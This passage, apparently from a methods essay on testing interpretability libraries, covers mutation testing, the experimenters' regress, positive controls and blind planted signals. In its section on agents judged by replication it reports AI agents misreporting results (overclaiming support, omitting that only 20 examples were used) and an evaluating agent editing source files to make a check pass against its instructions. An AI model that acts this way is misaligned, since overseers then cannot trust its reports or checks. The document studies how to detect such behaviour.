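| Position embeddings left out | Yes | Previous-token heads can't find the previous token |
| Every score doubled | No | The ranking stays the same |
| Edited activations discarded | No | The check edits nothing |
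| Gradients have the wrong sign | No | The check uses no gradients |
| Output matrices shown to the user transposed | No | The score uses only attention patterns |
| Padding not masked | No | All the prompts have the same length |
| Last MLP skipped | No | It comes after all five heads |

The mutation score is 4 out of 10. If a faulty library is equally likely to have any one of these bugs, it passes 60% of the time. If correct code passes 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. If those odds were 4 to 1 before the check, a pass raises the probability that the code is correct only from 80% to 86%.

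Finding induction heads in ten more models would probably catch the same four bugs. Zeroing the heads and measuring the loss would also catch the discarded edits, and comparing the final output with the original model's would catch the skipped MLP.

The mutation score depends heavily on the choice of bugs. Ten labelling errors might have given a score near 100%, and ten gradient errors would have given zero. A longer list based on real mistakes, such as those in the TransformerLens change log, would be more informative. With only ten bugs, four catches would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, even if the bugs were a random sample of all possible ones. The developer also has to confirm that each inserted bug changes something, because no test could catch, for example, the deletion of a normalisation scale that equals 1.

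### The experimenters' regress

A positive control relies on the published effect being real, but researchers established that effect with tools that could have had bugs of their own. The sociologist Harry Collins based a general objection to experiments on this kind of dependence. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* summarises his main example. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space-time, with a large aluminium bar. The bar registered about seven signals a day, but six other detectors found nothing. Physicists couldn't tell which detectors worked without knowing whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress, and argued that scientists escape it through social agreement rather than by purely experimental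 criteria.

The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration can solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that measures the wavelengths in light. If the spectrometer reproduces the Balmer series, a known set of lines in the spectrum of hydrogen, physicists have more reason to trust its other readings. Weber's critics similarly sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them in the data. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his analysis procedure.

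There were other reasons to doubt Weber's results. He had admitted that a programming error produced false coincidences between two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. His critics had exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results.

Collins objected that calibration works only if the artificial pulse affects the detector in nearly the same way as the real signal. One physicist doubted that it did, because a pulse applied to one end of a bar differs from a wave acting on the whole bar. When Weber argued that the waves might not be short pulses, the critics searched for longer ones and still found nothing. Franklin says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is not at all typical of physics experiments.

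Franklin's account of why physicists rejected Weber's results is convincing, because several separate lines of evidence pointed the same way. But Collins's condition is still a useful test of a positive control. A library that finds strong, clean induction heads may still miss a weak effect spread over many components. Tests with planted features have the same limitation, since nobody knows how closely those features resemble the ones in a real model.

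The check is most circular when researchers first established the effect with an ancestor of the tool being tested. Seth and colleagues built CircuitKIT on TransformerLens, and have validated seven of its 13 algorithms only on GPT-2 and the IOI task. Neel Nanda, who published the induction heatmaps for about 40 models, also co-created TransformerLens, so any library built on it could share code with the program that produced those heatmaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two programs has a 10% chance of containing a particular bug. The chance that both have it is 1% if different people wrote them independently, but 10% if one copied the routine from the other. In the second case, their agreement is no evidence that the routine is correct. The ROME replications had this problem because the teams shared the faulty code.

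The philosopher Ian Hacking's argument about microscopes suggests checking results with independent tools. Biologists trust that certain dense bodies in cells are real because ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes all show the same pattern of dots. These microscopes work differently, so they are unlikely to produce the same false pattern. Agreement between two libraries that share their hooks doesn't provide this kind of support.

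A developer can check induction heads more independently without hooks, by setting the five heads' output weights to zero in the original model and measuring the loss on repeated tokens. This requires only the model's own code. If the loss rises as much as the library reports for the same ablation, a bug in the library can't easily explain both results.

### Stopping when the expected answer appears

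Knowing what answer to expect also affects when people stop looking for mistakes. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, and stopped searching for systematic errors once their value matched their theory's prediction of 1. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and settled on a value close to 2.

A developer who knows which five heads should appear can easily stop looking for bugs once they do. If the library has three bugs and fixing one brings the heads into the top ten, the other two may remain. Trying different settings makes a faulty library more likely to pass. If it has a 10% chance of passing with any one combination of prompts and thresholds, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

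Adjusting a tool until it gives a known result can be justified. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo searched for particles with one-third or two-thirds of the electron's charge. His apparatus first gave a continuous range of charges. After he moved two plates further apart, it gave only whole multiples of that charge, and he reported finding no fractional charges. Franklin defends the adjustment because many earlier experiments had shown that charge comes in fixed units, so the first readings meant that the apparatus was faulty. This defence is much weaker for an interpretability effect that rests on one or two papers. A tool adjusted this way also can't provide new evidence for the result that guided the adjustment.

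Developers can reduce the problem by writing down the prompts, the score and the pass mark before running the check, and by recording every failed attempt. They can then debug on one effect and keep another for a single final test.

### Agents judged by replication

An AI agent that writes or tests a library may also know the expected answer, as Claude Opus 4.1 did with the IOI circuit. Haklay and colleagues found that the signs of this knowledge were easy to miss. As their research agent, the model never said that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and its reproduction contained errors.

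To find out whether the agent used its experimental results, they mixed the results with randomly shuffled versions:

**result shown to the agent = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result**

Accuracy changed little at lower values of α but fell substantially above 0.7, so the agent relied on the evidence to some extent. The lack of change at lower values is harder to interpret, because the agent might have used its memory or might still have seen the pattern through the noise.

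The published answers can also be doubtful. An earlier paper had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that repeated the published label would have scored better than one that accurately reported its own results.

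One proposed measure needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The measure scores a grouping of heads higher when heads in the same group are easier to exchange than heads in different groups. On five tasks, the groupings from published papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The measure doesn't test whether a group's description is right, but a memorised description can't raise the score by itself.

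Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, evaluated 30 pieces of interpretability research by running the code. Ten were replications by an AI agent, ten were the agent's answers to open-ended questions, and ten were repositories written by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. In a replication of the IOI circuit, the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the correct name, meaning it slightly preferred the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion.

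In another replication, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. Reading the code would have been enough to find this omission, but evaluators that could not run code agreed with human experts only about 45% of the time on average, compared with over 80% for those that could. The evaluating agent also needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this.

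Researchers in other fields have measured how often agents can guess a published result. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), a set of tasks from astrophysics papers, agents that couldn't run code and had to guess every answer matched the published values less than 9% of the time. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asks the agent for a study's effect size without giving it the data, and flags any answer within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect size.

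These low guessing rates probably don't apply to interpretability, where agents have only a few famous circuits to remember. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that contamination is worst for benchmarks based on published papers, and that agents with web access can also look up the answer during the test.

A developer can adapt Haklay and colleagues' noise test by giving the agent a deliberately broken library. If the agent still reports finding the five published heads, its report is no evidence that the library works. The developer can also train a small transformer from a new random seed. Xu's six copies of one model all learned the same task with different heads, so neither the agent nor the developer would know in advance which heads to look for.

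### Blind planted signals

Physicists searching for gravitational waves later developed a stricter test. During the 2009–2010 observing run of the LIGO and Virgo detectors, a few members of the collaborations were allowed to add fake signals secretly. According to LIGO, there could be zero, one or several, and the team would open the envelope containing the secret only after completing the searches. The best-known fake was added on 16 September 2010 and became known as "Big Dog", according to GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*. Analysts identified it as a strong candidate, with an estimated false alarm rate of less than one in 7,000 years.

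The team had already tested its software with many simulated signals that everyone knew about. The blind test also covered people's decisions, such as when to stop looking for errors and whether to announce a discovery. LIGO's *DARM recon* notes that the test was blind only by convention, since any member willing to break the rules could have found evidence of the injection. Planted signals also need checking. In this one, outdated code had reversed the sign of the signal in one data stream.

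The possibility of zero signals matters because it makes the test both a positive and a negative control. AuditBench was only partly blind. Its investigator didn't know which behaviour a model had, but every model had one.

A small interpretability team could copy the LIGO design. One person prepares eight copies of a small model and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to plant a circuit in it. That person fine-tunes the other copies on similar data without the circuit, so that signs of training don't reveal which copies have it, and seals the list. The tester fixes the thresholds, runs the library on all eight, and records whether each copy has a planted circuit and which heads it uses. A tester who guessed would have a 1 in 256 chance of classifying all eight correctly, and a smaller chance of also naming the right heads. An agent can take the same test if it can't read the answer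 file.

### An order for testing a new library

It makes sense to start with checks that take little effort and point directly to a faulty routine. If a published effect then fails to appear, the developer has already ruled out many possible bugs.

1. **Compare activations with the original model's.** Use the same weight processing, prompts of several tokens and every layer and head. This catches wrong layers, wrong positions, swapped heads and errors of scale.
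2. **Run each prompt alone and in a padded batch.** Differences at the real tokens reveal batching errors.
3. **Compare every score with a slow calculation on random inputs.** Include non-symmetric matrices to catch wrong formulas, and use small changes in the input to check gradients.
4. **Edit an activation and calculate the expected output separately.** This catches interventions that change nothing or change the wrong thing.
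5. **Recover a published effect with settings fixed in advance.** Choose one that names particular components and includes an intervention, to catch errors in how the routines work together.
6. **Repeat the analysis on untrained models and blind planted answers.** This tests for unsound methods, and for people or agents who find what they expect.
7. **Insert known bugs and rerun the checks.** Any bug that survives shows where the checks themselves are too weak.
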